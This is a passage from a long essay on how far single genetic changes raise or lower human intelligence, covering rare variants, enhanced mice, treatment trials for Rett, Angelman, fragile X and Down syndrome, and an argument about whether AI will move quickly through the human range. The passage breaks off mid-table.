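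The duplicated stretch is about 865,000 DNA letters long and contains four genes (EDAR, SH3RF3, SEPT10 and SOWAHC). Thirty-six people carried it, about one in 7,200. They scored higher than people without the duplication, and also higher than people with no deletion or duplication of any gene, so the result does not depend on comparing them with carriers of harmful changes.

Judging by the number of carriers, the measured gain must have been roughly 6 to 10 IQ points. The average of 36 people has a standard error of 15/√36, or 2.5 points, and a difference has to be about two and a half to four standard errors to stand out among several hundred genes, depending on how strict the test is. The true effect is probably smaller than the measured one, as with other rare variants that pass a strict test.

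The duplication may not raise intelligence in young people. The median age in the study was about 61, and Huguet and colleagues suggest that the extra copies might protect the brain against ageing. *Mapping the impacts of DNA modifications to better understand neurodevelopment* (2025), from their institute, CHU Sainte-Justine, makes a stronger claim. It reports that older carriers had declined less than other people of the same age. But the main analysis compared different people's scores and did not track the same people over time. Someone with a high score at 65 may have declined slowly or started higher. Testing carriers in their teens could show which explanation is right.

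Huguet and colleagues expect larger studies to find more helpful changes like this one. Most deletions and duplications contain several genes, so harm from neighbouring genes may hide the benefit of an extra copy of one gene. That is possible, but so far only one of the twenty changes counted is helpful, and the other nineteen are harmful.

### CRB1 and KLOTHO

Two faulty copies of the gene CRB1 cause another inherited eye disease. Wright and colleagues compared 21 people who had it with 42 people who had lost their sight for other genetic reasons. The CRB1 group was better at learning a list of words (p = 0.001) and at remembering it later (p = 0.007), but the two groups did not differ significantly in overall verbal IQ.

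Because the study made twelve comparisons, a strict correction for chance findings would require a p-value below about 0.004, and only the immediate word-list result meets it. The CRB1 group had also lost their sight earlier than the comparison group, at an average age of 4 instead of nearly 7, and could see less when they took the tests. The people with other eye diseases had higher verbal IQs than the general population too, which suggests that blindness, education or the kind of person who volunteers explains part of the result. At most, the study points to an advantage in one kind of memory.

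Early evidence was stronger for KL-VS, a version of the KLOTHO gene. About a quarter of people carry one copy. In 2014 Dena Dubal and colleagues reported that carriers did better on cognitive tests in a combined sample of 718 people aged 52 to 85, and press reports put the gain at about 6 IQ points. Later studies did not consistently find this advantage. Among about 1,500 Danes aged 92 to 100, people with one copy did worse than people with none.

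A gain of 6 points from such a common variant was never very likely. It would explain this much of the variance in IQ:

0.25 × 0.75 × 6² / 15² = 0.03

That is 3% of the variation in intelligence. Spain and colleagues (2016) cite a search of the whole genome in nearly 18,000 children, in which the most influential common variant explained less than 0.2% of the variation. A search of nearly 54,000 adults gave similar results. These searches would have found an effect fifteen times as large before any other.

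### Mice with better memories

Some mice learn better after genetic changes that researchers could never make in people. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B and nicknamed them Doogie, after a child prodigy in an American television series.

NR2B is part of the NMDA receptor, which detects when two signals reach a neuron at nearly the same time. The receptor opens only if glutamate binds to it while the neuron is already active. Calcium then flows in and starts the process that strengthens the synapse. Receptors that contain NR2B stay open longer, so signals can be further apart in time and still count as simultaneous. Young animals have more NR2B than adults, which may be one reason they learn some things more easily. The extra gene copies kept NR2B levels high in the adult forebrain.

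Tang and colleagues used several standard tests. In one, a mouse explored two objects, and the researchers later replaced one with a new object. A mouse that remembers the old object spends more time exploring the new one. The Doogie mice and ordinary mice did equally well after an hour. The Doogie mice did better after one day and after three, but not after a week. They also learned more quickly where a platform was hidden in a pool of cloudy water. They had stronger memories of a place where they had received an electric shock, and lost their fear of it sooner once the shocks stopped.

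Other enhanced strains followed, about thirty by 2009. Some have an extra or more active gene, and others lack one. For example, mice without the serotonin receptor 5-HT1B remember places better.

Several of these strains have known disadvantages. In 2001 Feng Wei and colleagues found that Doogie mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly than other mice to lasting pain from inflammation. Mice that lacked the enzyme CDK5 in the adult brain learned some tasks better but had seizures more easily. Permanently raising the activity of CREB, a protein involved in forming long-term memories, made it harder for mice to recall what they had learned about a place. Wang and colleagues, who improved recognition memory by making mice produce more of a different enzyme, warned that strengthening one kind of memory might weaken another.

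If the reasoning behind Algernon's law is right, the strains that lack a gene are probably at some disadvantage in the wild, even if they show none in a laboratory cage.

The results are also hard to translate into human terms. The tests mostly measure how fast a mouse forms a memory and how long it keeps it, and a person who remembers a room for three days instead of one does not necessarily reason better. Laboratories have also tested many altered strains, often in small groups, and are more likely to publish an improvement than a null result.

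Human genetics gives another reason for caution, because variants that make NR2B receptors overactive can cause severe epilepsy and intellectual disability. These variants change the receptor itself, whereas the Doogie mice had more of a normal one. Still, no human variant in this gene is known to improve learning as the extra receptors did in the mice.

### Changes that enlarged the human cortex

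Genetic changes must have raised human intelligence, because our ancestors once had brains about the size of a chimpanzee's, a third as large as ours. Two genes found only in the human lineage probably contributed.

One candidate is ARHGAP11B, a gene that arose about five million years ago when part of an older gene was copied. Later, a single letter in the copy changed from C to G, creating a new splice site that gave the protein a new ending. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues found that the new protein makes certain stem cells in the developing cortex multiply more, which leads to more neurons. When researchers put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex, the fetuses had a larger cortex with some folds. They ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved. Mice with the gene also had a larger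 cortex and were somewhat better at adjusting when a task changed.

NOTCH2NL is a family of partial copies of the gene NOTCH2 that seems to have become active between three and four million years ago. In 2018 two groups of researchers, led by David Haussler and Pierre Vanderhaeghen, reported that these genes delay when stem cells in the cortex turn into neurons, which gives the stem cells more time to divide and eventually produces more neurons. When Haussler's group removed the genes from human brain tissue growing in a dish, the tissue's cells matured too soon.

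These are the best examples of small genetic changes that made a brain more capable, and in ARHGAP11B a change to one letter of DNA seems to have been essential. But nobody can measure how much either change helped the first individuals who carried it. The brain took about three million years to triple in size, and many other genes changed during that time. The first carrier of the new ARHGAP11B may have had only slightly more neurons than their parents.

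An extra copy of 1q21.1, a region of chromosome 1 that contains several NOTCH2NL genes, is associated with a larger brain but lower cognitive scores. People usually have two copies of this region, but some have one (a deletion) or three (a duplication). In 2021, Ida Sønderby and colleagues compared brain scans from 28 people with a deletion, 22 with a duplication and 37,088 with neither. People with the deletion had a smaller skull volume and cortical surface than usual, and people with the duplication had larger ones. Both groups did worse than usual on cognitive tests, with the larger loss among people with the deletion. Both changes also raise the risk of autism and schizophrenia.

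The region contains other genes, so NOTCH2NL may not be what lowers the scores. But the result shows that more of something that helped the species in the past does not necessarily help a person now. Since NOTCH2NL first appeared, natural selection has had three million years to adjust other genes to the usual number of copies. In a person with an extra set, the brain grows larger, but the other genes are not adjusted to the extra copies.

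### Thousands of variants worth a fraction of a point

Nearly all known genetic differences that raise intelligence are common variants, and each has a very small effect. A variant that explains 0.2% of the variance in IQ and is present in half of all gene copies raises IQ by just under one point per copy, and most variants raise it by far less.

Many small genetic differences together matter a good deal. *Polygenic burden has broader impact on health, cognition, and socioeconomic outcomes* compared their influence with that of high-risk deletions and duplications among about 28,000 Finns. Among the 708 people who had a high-risk deletion or duplication but no diagnosis of a severe disorder, the odds of reaching a higher level of education were 0.77 times those of other people. For people with the lowest polygenic scores for education, the figure was 0.31. Part of the gap for people with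 low scores probably comes from their homes, because parents who pass on a low score also tend to have less schooling. The deletions and duplications would have appeared more harmful if the study had included carriers with a diagnosis.

If low scores come from having many unfavourable variants, a person with nearly all the favourable ones might be extraordinarily intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that such a person could have an IQ on the order of 1,000, if the scale were still meaningful that high. The arithmetic can be reproduced by assuming that N variants have equal, additive effects and that each is present in half of all gene copies. The average person then has N favourable copies out of a possible 2N, and someone with all 2N would be √(2N) genetic standard deviations (SDs) above average. If common variants explain 20% of the variance in IQ, one genetic SD is 15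 × √0.2, or 6.7 points.

| Number of variants (N) | Effect of each copy (IQ points) | Gain from having them all (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 950 |

The possible total effect is larger when each variant's effect is smaller. With 10,000 variants, almost everyone has close to half of the favourable copies, so people alive today cover only a very small part of the possible range.

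Few people would take the bottom row literally. The effects of variants add up fairly well within the ordinary range, but nobody has observed a person with anything near 20,000 favourable copies. Two variants that speed up the same process may each help alone but do harm together, as the effects of an extra set of genes at 1q21.1 might suggest. Many of the identified variants are also only markers that tend to be inherited along with the DNA letter that makes the difference. And an IQ score is a ranking, so an IQ of 1,000 is undefined. But breeders did take maize and chickens far beyond their original range, even though they also had no guarantee that effects would keep adding up. People could probably go some way past the present maximum, but there is no good basis for saying how far.

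Estimates of what someone could do in one generation are much lower. Suppose that parents had ten embryos and chose the one with the highest polygenic score. The best of ten is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, and half of the variation in scores is between siblings, so

expected gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(share of variance the score explains / 2)

Choosing an embryo by a score that explains 5% of the variance gives a gain of 3.7 IQ points, and a score that explains 20% gives 7.3. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated a gain of 11.5 points because they assumed that a future score would capture about half of the variance. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from the scores available then. They also noted that the chosen embryo could easily have a lower IQ than one of its siblings, because the score misses most of what makes siblings differ.

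### The largest loss and the largest gain

A single change with a large benefit might exist unnoticed, because people who are doing unusually well don't go to a clinic to find out why. The search for helpful changes has therefore been much less thorough than the search for harmful ones. Spain and colleagues looked for helpful changes by comparing 1,409 people from roughly the top 3 in 10,000 for intelligence with 3,253 people from the general population, using a chip that detects known variants in protein-coding genes. No single variant was reliably more common among the gifted. The tentative associations they found mostly involved rare variants that gifted people were less likely to have.

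That search could have detected a large effect. If a variant added 30 points and one person in 10,000 carried it, about 35 of the gifted group would have had it and probably none of the others. The search would have missed a variant that was new in one child, because it would not be on the chip.

New variants of this kind are probably not common, because Swedish conscripts in the top 4% resembled their brothers about as much as other conscripts did. A few individuals could still owe their ability to a single new variant, since so few cases would not noticeably change the average resemblance between brothers.

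The largest credible loss from a change in one gene is about 75 IQ points, in males with fragile X syndrome who make almost no FMRP. The largest credible gain comes from the 2q12.3 duplication and is probably less than 10 points, an estimate based on 36 people. A faulty copy of KDM5B lowers IQ by about the same amount. The RIMS1 family may have gained more, but nobody knows which of their genes was responsible, or whether any was. On present evidence, the largest loss from a single change is at least seven times the largest gain.

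## Can the damage be repaired?

Raising the intelligence of a healthy brain with a single change seems very hard, but repairing a brain with a known fault may be easier. If the brain is otherwise normally built, correcting the fault should restore much of the lost ability, even in an adult. Late correction should help much less if the fault changed how the brain grew.

### Adult mice that recover from Rett syndrome

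The best evidence for a broken part comes from Rett syndrome. Girls with this condition seem to develop normally for 6 to 18 months, then lose speech, the use of their hands and often the ability to walk. The cause is a fault in MECP2, a gene on the X chromosome. Its protein attaches to DNA all over the genome and affects the activity of many other genes. Neurogene, a company developing a treatment, estimates that the condition affects one girl in 10,000.

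In 2007 Jacky Guy, Adrian Bird and colleagues tested whether mice that had already fallen ill could recover. *Treating Rett syndrome* describes their method. They inserted a stop sequence into the mouse gene, Mecp2, that kept it switched off. The mice also had an enzyme that cut out the stop sequence only after an injection of the drug tamoxifen. Without the injection, the males were just like males with no Mecp2. According to *MeCP2 post-translational modifications*, males without Mecp2 look healthy until they are 3 to 8 weeks old, then develop tremors, irregular breathing and trouble moving, and die at 6 to 10 weeks.

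Guy and colleagues waited for the symptoms to appear before they injected the tamoxifen. The protein returned to 80% of its normal level, the neurological symptoms receded and the mice lived a normal lifespan. Adult females, which have the fault in only some of their cells, also recovered. But when the researchers switched the gene on suddenly, about half of the mice became ill and died, so they spread the injections over several weeks.

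The experiment mainly measured signs such as gait, tremor and breathing, and the strengthening of synapses in the hippocampus. It therefore showed that very sick animals could recover, but it didn't test whether they could learn as well as other mice. *Activation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Reverses Cognitive and Respiratory Symptoms* (Howell, Sceniak and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence on memory. Adult female mice with one faulty copy of Mecp2 are poor at remembering, long afterwards, that a sound came with a shock. When Howell and colleagues made neurons in the prefrontal cortex more active, without repairing the gene, both this memory and the animals' breathing improved. The circuits for the memory must already have been present, but not active enough.

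The reverse experiment also suggests that the brain needs this gene all the time. In 2011 Christopher McGraw, Huda Zoghbi and colleagues let mice grow up with a working Mecp2 gene and then deleted it in adulthood. The mice developed much the same symptoms as mice born without it.

Repair in adulthood is still imperfect. *Molecular Systems Biology of Neurodevelopmental Disorders, Rett Syndrome as an Archetype* reports that mice recover more fully when the gene is restored earlier in life. *Unconventional Transcriptional Response to Environmental Enrichment in a Mouse Model* adds that full recovery requires the normal amount of protein in enough neurons, and that even a slight error in the amount seems harmful.

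### Age limits in Angelman syndrome and SYNGAP1 deficiency

Angelman syndrome causes severe intellectual disability, seizures and poor balance, and most people with it don't speak. The gene involved, UBE3A, is unusual because neurons use only the copy from the mother. The father's copy is normally intact, but a strand of RNA, the UBE3A antisense transcript, keeps it silent. A child who lacks a working copy from the mother therefore still has an intact copy in every neuron, but makes almost no protein from it.

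In mice, the result of repair depends heavily on age, even though this looks like an ideal case for it. *Developmental studies in fragile X syndrome* summarises an experiment in which researchers restored Ube3a, the mouse version of the gene, at different ages. The last row of the table comes from *Antisense oligonucleotide therapy rescues disturbed brain rhythms and sleep*, which used a drug that blocks the silencing RNA.

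| Feature of the mice | When restoring the gene helped |
|---|---|
| Anxiety, repetitive behaviour, seizures | Only from before birth |
| Movement | From about three weeks of age, but not in adults |
| Strengthening of synapses in the hippocampus | At any age |
| Brain rhythms and sleep | In young and adult mice |

A later study, *Assessing the requirements of prenatal UBE3A expression for rescue of behavioral phenotypes*, puts the critical time for a full recovery of behaviour between birth and three weeks of age, about when mice are weaned. Losing up to half of the protein before birth did not significantly affect the behaviours tested.

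The synapses of adult mice recovered, but their behaviour mostly did not. *Molecular Evolution, Neurodevelopmental Roles and Clinical Significance* reports that switching the father's copy back on in adulthood failed to restore cognitive abilities. A treatment can therefore correct a measurement that seems closely related to learning without restoring the ability to learn, which is a good reason not to rely on biomarkers in human trials.

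Researchers also removed Ube3a from mice that had developed normally. *Delayed loss of UBE3A reduces the expression of Angelman syndrome-associated phenotypes* found that adult mice could pass most of the tests without the protein, although a few behaviours still required it. Removing Mecp2 from adult mice had nearly the opposite result.

SYNGAP1 falls between the two. People with one faulty copy of this gene usually have intellectual disability and epilepsy. Mice with one working copy make about half the normal amount of its protein, SynGAP, and form an abnormal balance of excitatory and inhibitory synapses early in life. According to *Re-expression of SynGAP protein in adulthood improves translatable measures of brain function*, repair in newborn mice improved working memory, anxiety and excessive movement. Repair in adults did not improve these, but it did improve a longer-lasting kind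 of memory and made seizures less likely. It also eliminated abnormal bursts of electrical activity, which grow worse during sleep in both the mice and patients.

### Genes that build a brain and genes that keep it running

These differences make sense if some genes mainly help to build the brain and others keep the finished brain working. A neuron without MeCP2 works badly, but it is alive and mostly in the right place, so it can improve when the protein returns. However, if a missing protein has made neurons connect in the wrong pattern, restoring the protein may not correct the connections.

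Many connections form during critical periods, stretches of early life when experience shapes a circuit much more easily than it can later. In classic experiments in the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for several weeks. When they reopened it, the eye was healthy, but the kittens were nearly blind in it because most neurons in the visual cortex now responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for longer had no such effect.

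Critical periods end partly because a mesh of molecules called a perineuronal net forms around certain neurons and makes their connections harder to change. *Developmental studies in fragile X syndrome* describes work by Gu and colleagues, who found too many of these nets in the hippocampus of Angelman mice as epilepsy developed. Restoring Ube3a at about three weeks of age reduced both the nets and the tendency to epilepsy, but restoring it in adults reduced neither.

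It isn't clear which human age corresponds to three weeks in a mouse. The two species don't develop in the same order or at a constant ratio, and human brains keep maturing for more than twenty years. A treatment window of a few weeks in mice could correspond to the first months of a child's life or the first several years.

Timing also matters because even someone whose brain was completely repaired would still have to learn everything they had missed. Suppose a ten-year-old has the skills of a typical two-year-old, and a treatment restores an ordinary pace of learning. A year later, the child would have the skills of a typical three-year-old but would still be at the floor of most IQ tests, even though the treatment had worked perfectly. A twelve-week trial may therefore be too short to detect a real gain in reasoning.

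### Fragile X drugs that worked in mice

No trial has yet restored the missing protein, FMRP, in people with fragile X syndrome. The drugs tested so far were meant to compensate for its absence, mostly by reducing the excessive signalling through the glutamate receptor mGluR5 that researchers found in mice.

| Drug | Participants | Main measure | Better than placebo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavoglurant (blocks mGluR5) | 175 adults and 139 adolescents, in two trials | Problem behaviour | No |
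| Basimglurant (blocks mGluR5) | 183 adolescents and adults | Anxiety and mood | No |
| Arbaclofen (reduces glutamate release) | 125 adolescents and adults and 172 children, in two trials | Social avoidance | No |
| Mavoglurant with language training | About 100 children aged roughly 3 to 6 | Communication | No |

The trials in the first three rows are less informative about intelligence than people often assume, because they mainly used ratings of behaviour. A drug could in principle have improved someone's reasoning without reducing their anxiety. The trial in young children is more informative. Critics had argued that earlier participants were too old and were given nothing to learn while they took the drug. This trial changed both conditions, and the drug still did not help. But even these children had lived without FMRP for several years, and blocking one receptor makes up for only a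 small part of what the protein does.

Zatolmilast acts on a different process, the breakdown of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that neurons use in forming memories. Cyclic AMP is low in cells from people with fragile X, and the drug inhibits PDE4D, an enzyme that breaks it down. In the phase 2 trial, 30 men took the drug for twelve weeks and a placebo for twelve weeks, in random order. Tetra Therapeutics, which developed the drug, announced a significant improvement in language-related cognition, and caregivers also reported better language and daily functioning. Combined scores for vocabulary and reading were about 5 points higher on the drug than on the placebo, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

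This was the first good sign of a cognitive gain from any drug for fragile X. However, Shionogi (2026), which now owns the drug, reported in a letter to families that two larger trials had missed their main targets. Adults aged 18 to 45 did not improve significantly on the combined vocabulary and reading score. Participants aged 9 to 17 did not improve significantly on their main measures, which were caregivers' ratings of language and daily functioning.

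The adults' caregivers did report significant improvements in language and daily functioning. Shionogi calls this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems fair, since the same ratings showed no benefit in the younger group. *Shionogi Update on Zatolmilast Fragile X Clinical Trial Findings* (2026), from FRAXA, a research foundation run by parents of people with fragile X, reports that many families in the trial believe the medicine works. FRAXA thinks the tests may be missing a real benefit. That is possible, but the smaller trial had found a benefit on the same cognitive test that showed none in the larger adult trial, so chance probably inflated the earlier result.

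Another drug, CTH120, entered a phase 2a trial in adult men in June 2026 (Pinching, 2026, *Connecta launches phase 2a trial of neuroplasticity modulator*). It acts on TrkB, a receptor that helps synapses change.

Replacing FMRP itself would be a fairer test of the broken-part idea. *Developmental studies in fragile X syndrome* reports that switching on its gene, FMR1, in adult mice is enough to restore behaviours related to learning. In 2018 Shawn Liu, Rudolf Jaenisch and colleagues removed the chemical tags that silence FMR1 in cells from patients. The gene became active again and neurons grown from the cells lost their abnormal electrical activity, but nobody has done this throughout a human brain.

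### The spare gene in Angelman syndrome

In Angelman syndrome, researchers have come closer to restoring the missing part. Apazunersen is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short piece of synthetic genetic material that attaches to a chosen RNA, in this case the one that silences the father's copy of UBE3A. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord, from which it can reach the brain.

Early results looked good. RTTNews' *Ultragenyx Presents Positive Update on GTX-102 Angelman Syndrome Program*, which uses an earlier name for the drug, reports that 40 patients had gained an average of 6.7 points on a scale of cognitive growth after 48 weeks, more than the 5 points that count as a meaningful change. But every patient had received the drug, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from growing older, getting used to the test, or the hopes of the families and testers.

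A controlled trial then found no benefit. *Ultragenyx' Apazunersen Fails Primary End Point in Phase 3 Angelman Trial* (Meglio, 2026) reports that about 129 children aged 4 to 17 received either the drug or a sham procedure for 48 weeks, without knowing which. Ultragenyx (2026), the drug's maker, reported no difference in cognition that could support a benefit. It also found none in a combined measure of cognition, understanding of language, behaviour, movement and sleep, or in any of the measure's five parts. With about 65 children in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of roughly half an SD, so it might have missed a much smaller benefit.

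The age limits in mice could explain the failure, since even a four-year-old may be past the critical period. There are at least two other possible explanations. The drug may not have restored enough protein in enough neurons, and doctors cannot take samples from a living child's brain to check. The children also all had a deletion that removes UBE3A together with several neighbouring genes, including some for GABA receptors, and reactivating the father's UBE3A does not replace the other genes.

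A smaller study by the same company, Ultragenyx, could help to separate these explanations. The company designed it for about 60 people in two groups, children aged 1 to 3 who have the deletion and older children with a fault only in UBE3A. Only the second group includes untreated children for comparison, so any gain in the toddlers will be hard to interpret. After the failed trial, Ultragenyx said it would reconsider the whole programme. pharmaphorum's *Ultragenyx to slash costs after Angelman trial failure* (2026) notes that another company, Ionis, is running a phase 3 trial of a similar drug.

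Very early treatment is further along in Dravet syndrome, in which a fault in one copy of the gene SCN1A causes severe epilepsy in the first year of life and slows development soon after. Encoded Therapeutics (2026) reported in December that, at the dose it intends to use, seizures had fallen by a median of 90% about a year after its gene therapy. Cognitive scores had also moved steadily away from the usual course of the disease over 76 weeks. In September, it had reported this divergence in children treated before age two. These trials compare patients with records of untreated children, the same weakness that made the early Angelman results misleading. Fewer seizures may also explain part of any cognitive improvement.

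### Gene therapy for Rett syndrome

Two companies are each testing a one-time treatment that uses a harmless virus to carry a working MECP2 gene into the brain. Controlling the dose is the main difficulty, because boys with an extra copy of MECP2 also have severe intellectual disability. Both treatments are therefore designed to limit how much of the gene's protein each cell makes.

Berry-Kravis, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Efficacy Results from the REVEAL Part A Phase 1/2 Trial*, report on the first 12 patients to receive one of these products, TSHA-102. The patients were aged 6 to 21. Untreated girls rarely gain new skills after the age of six, and the study counted only milestones that a patient had less than a 6.7% chance of gaining without treatment. At that rate, fewer than one of the 12 would be expected to gain a milestone. After at least a year, all 12 had gained at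 least one, and together they had gained 31. Some could now use words, follow an instruction, feed themselves or walk with support.

Independent raters judged the milestones from video, so wishful thinking is less likely to explain the gains. Adults and adolescents gained nearly as many milestones as the younger children (15 against 16). If this result holds up, it is the closest human parallel to Guy's results in mice.

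Neurogene reports a similar result for its product, NGN-401. All ten participants who received the current dose gained at least one milestone, 47 in total. Another participant died in 2024 from an extreme immune reaction after a higher dose, which the company no longer uses.

It is harder to tell how much of this reflects better thinking. Someone who starts to feed herself may have regained control of her hands without any change in understanding. Most people with Rett syndrome can neither speak nor point, which makes it hard for them to show what they know, so a new word could reflect better control of speech or a better grasp of language. Berry-Kravis and colleagues gave seven of the patients a language test but did not publish scores showing how much they changed. Doctors' ratings of overall severity had improved in only 3 of the 12 patients after a year, and in 4 of the 7 followed for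 at least 18 months.

Neither therapy has been tested against a control group. A family whose daughter has just had gene therapy may practise skills with her far more than before, which could itself lead to gains, and the Angelman trial is a recent reason to be cautious about such gains. The larger trials now under way have the same problem, because they also compare patients with their own past. Taysha Gene Therapies (2026) has treated 17 patients with TSHA-102 and expects results in the first half of 2027. Neurogene expects results for NGN-401 in the second half.

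Trofinetide, the only approved drug for Rett syndrome, is a modified fragment of a growth factor and does not restore MeCP2. It did better than a placebo in a controlled trial of 187 girls and women, where scores on a 90-point symptom questionnaire improved by about 5 points with the drug and 2 with the placebo. The questionnaire mostly covers behaviour, movement and breathing, so this is not evidence of a cognitive gain.

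### Taking away the extra chromosome

Down syndrome is caused by an extra chromosome rather than a missing gene, so a repair would have to reduce the activity of some 230 genes. An alternative is to correct a single consequence, such as the excess inhibition in the hippocampus. Drugs that reduce this inhibition improve learning in mice. Roche tested such a drug, basmisanil, in about 170 adolescents and young adults with Down syndrome and found no improvement in cognition or daily functioning.

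A small study of the hormone GnRH had a more encouraging result. GnRH controls puberty and fertility, but some of the neurons that make it also connect to brain regions involved in memory. In 2022 Maria Manfredi-Lozano, Vincent Prevot and colleagues reported that mice with a condition like Down syndrome lose these neurons as they mature, and that restoring regular pulses of GnRH improved their memory. The researchers then gave seven men with Down syndrome a pump that delivered a pulse every two hours for six months. Six did better on a short cognitive test, and brain scans showed stronger connections between several regions.

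There was no placebo group, and people often score higher when they retake a test. The test is also a screening tool for dementia, so it is only a rough measure of intelligence. The result justifies a larger trial, but it is weaker evidence than the zatolmilast result was before that drug failed.

In laboratory-grown cells, researchers have silenced or removed the extra chromosome that causes Down syndrome. In 2013 Jun Jiang, Jeanne Lawrence and colleagues took XIST, the gene that silences one X chromosome in females, and inserted it into one of the three copies of chromosome 21 in stem cells from a person with the condition. It switched off most of that copy's genes, and the cells then multiplied faster and formed early neural structures more readily. In 2025 Ryotaro Hashizume and colleagues used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut the extra copy in many places, which made cells lose it.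 At best this worked in about 30% of cells, and gene activity in those cells moved back towards normal.

Neither method is close to being a treatment. A brain has about 86 billion neurons to reach, and cutting a chromosome in many places risks damaging the two copies that the cell needs. Even a perfect method would come late if used after birth, because the brain has already made most of its neurons by then, and too few of them. Silencing the extra genes would not supply the missing neurons, but it might help the existing ones work better and reduce the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

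### Which disorders look like one broken part?

The evidence that the damage can be repaired is strongest for Rett syndrome. Adult mice with the condition recover when they regain the missing protein, and healthy adult mice fall ill when they lose it. The first patients treated have gained skills at ages when untreated patients almost never do. The evidence is weakest for Down syndrome, because the extra chromosome changes the number of neurons and the size of several brain regions before birth.

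Angelman syndrome often involves a single gene with an intact spare copy, but late repair may do little, as in Down syndrome, because in mice the gene matters most in the first weeks of life. SYNGAP1 deficiency seems to disrupt both the brain's development and its later function, so repair in an adult might improve memory and reduce seizures without producing a typical mind. How much of fragile X syndrome can be reversed is still unknown because no drug so far has restored the missing protein. In phenylketonuria, diet can prevent most of the harm only if it starts in infancy.

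Whether a disorder can be treated as a single fault depends on the person's age as well as the gene. At conception, nearly all of these conditions except Down syndrome involve a fault in a gene or a short stretch of DNA, and correcting it then would probably prevent the disability. In most of them, the brain then develops with the fault, and by adulthood it may have billions of altered connections that no single repair can correct. As of December 2026, no controlled trial for any of these disorders has shown a large gain in general intelligence from a treatment begun after infancy.

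## Do these disorders show that AI will pass quickly through the human range?

A mouse with Rett syndrome can recover in adulthood once it regains a single missing protein, because the rest of its brain is already in place. The narrow-range argument starts from small physical differences like this one and ends with a forecast about machines. It has three steps:

1. Human brains are nearly identical.
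2. Little design work therefore separates a brain at the bottom of the human range from one at the top.
3. Engineers who have built a machine at the bottom will therefore soon build one at the top.

In another post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gave the example of an AI that reaches the level of an average person on the first day of 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. He found the argument very convincing when he first heard it, but later came to doubt it. If one of its steps is wrong, AI could still pass through the human range that quickly, but the similarity of human brains would be no reason to expect it.

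### Alike in DNA, in wiring or in working state?

Human brains are nearly identical by some measures but not by others. Two unrelated people differ at roughly one DNA letter in a thousand, and their brains have the same major parts, but their wiring is much less alike. A man with fragile X syndrome has the usual brain regions and cell types, yet his connections differ from other people's in billions of places.

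Brains also differ in their working state, meaning their signals and chemistry at a given moment. When a man with phenylketonuria went without his drug for a week, he found it harder to read and concentrate, although his DNA had not changed. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the most extreme example, a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass the level of a living one.

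A reader objected in the comments that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and replied that this was her point, since two brains can look alike and still differ in whatever makes one of them work.

The argument depends on a measure by which brains are nearly identical and which also tracks how hard they are to design. The number of DNA letters that differ is a poor measure of how hard it is to find the right ones, though DNA seems the best candidate because the genome is the nearest thing a brain has to a plan. The genome has about three billion letters, and each could change into three others, so about nine billion single-letter changes are possible. A laboratory that has a healthy genome for comparison can often find a harmful change within days, but someone who had only the faulty genome and didn't know what a working one looked like might have to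 try billions of changes.

### A yard full of rocket cars

Grace objects mainly to the second step. The most intelligent people may have brains that are "better instantiations of the same design" rather than brains with a better design.

She compares them to a yard of rocket cars, some of which can drive at a few hundred miles per hour while others barely move. A motor enthusiast who is building a car from scratch notices how similar they all look, and concludes that once his own car reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be very fast. He is wrong because a rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. Fixing the tank might take an afternoon, but it took about two centuries to get from the first car that could exceed two miles per hour to a rocket car.

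In phenylketonuria, only one liver enzyme is missing, and the brain develops almost normally if a special diet starts early. An AI with the same test score as an untreated adult with the disorder would have no such hidden potential. Its makers could not raise its score by fixing a single defect, because they would never have built the other abilities that a normal brain has.

The comparison with a broken fuel tank fits other disorders less well. In Angelman syndrome, restoring the missing protein late seems to do little, probably because the brain has already grown without it. A better comparison is a car whose parts all came from a faulty mould. Repairing the mould does nothing for that car, but the next one will be fine without anyone redesigning it. Grace's objection still holds, because the correct design already exists even when restoring the protein comes too late for a particular brain.

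The comparison is weakest for the upper half of the range. Most inherited differences in the ordinary range come from common variants that leave genes intact, so someone with an IQ of 100 is not a broken version of someone with an IQ of 140. Their brains are more like slightly different adjustments of the same working design. But someone who didn't already have that design could not produce the more capable brain through small adjustments alone.

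Grace's other argument is that human intelligence varies because of harmful mutations, which keep arising and build up until selection removes them as fast as they appear. If intelligence depends on many genes, people will therefore differ in it whether a better brain would be easy or nearly impossible to design. She thinks the human range would be informative only if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. There is little genetic evidence of such a relationship, because single changes can lower IQ far more than any is known to raise it.

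### Why the evidence barely changes the odds

Grace's second argument is a point about probability. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the first is true) / P(evidence if the second is true)

Here the first hypothesis is that the design distance across the human range is short, and the second is that it is long. The evidence is that people with very similar brains differ greatly in ability. Let m be the chance that mutation alone would produce differences this large. If it would, the evidence is certain to appear under both hypotheses. If it would not, suppose that the evidence has a 90% chance of appearing when the distance is short and a 20% chance when it is long. Then:

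P(evidence if short) = m + 0.9 × (1 − m)

P(evidence if long) = m + 0.2 × (1 − m)

For someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, the results are:

| Chance that mutation alone is enough (m) | P(evidence if short) | P(evidence if long) | Ratio | Probability afterwards that the distance is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 61% |
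| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 52% |

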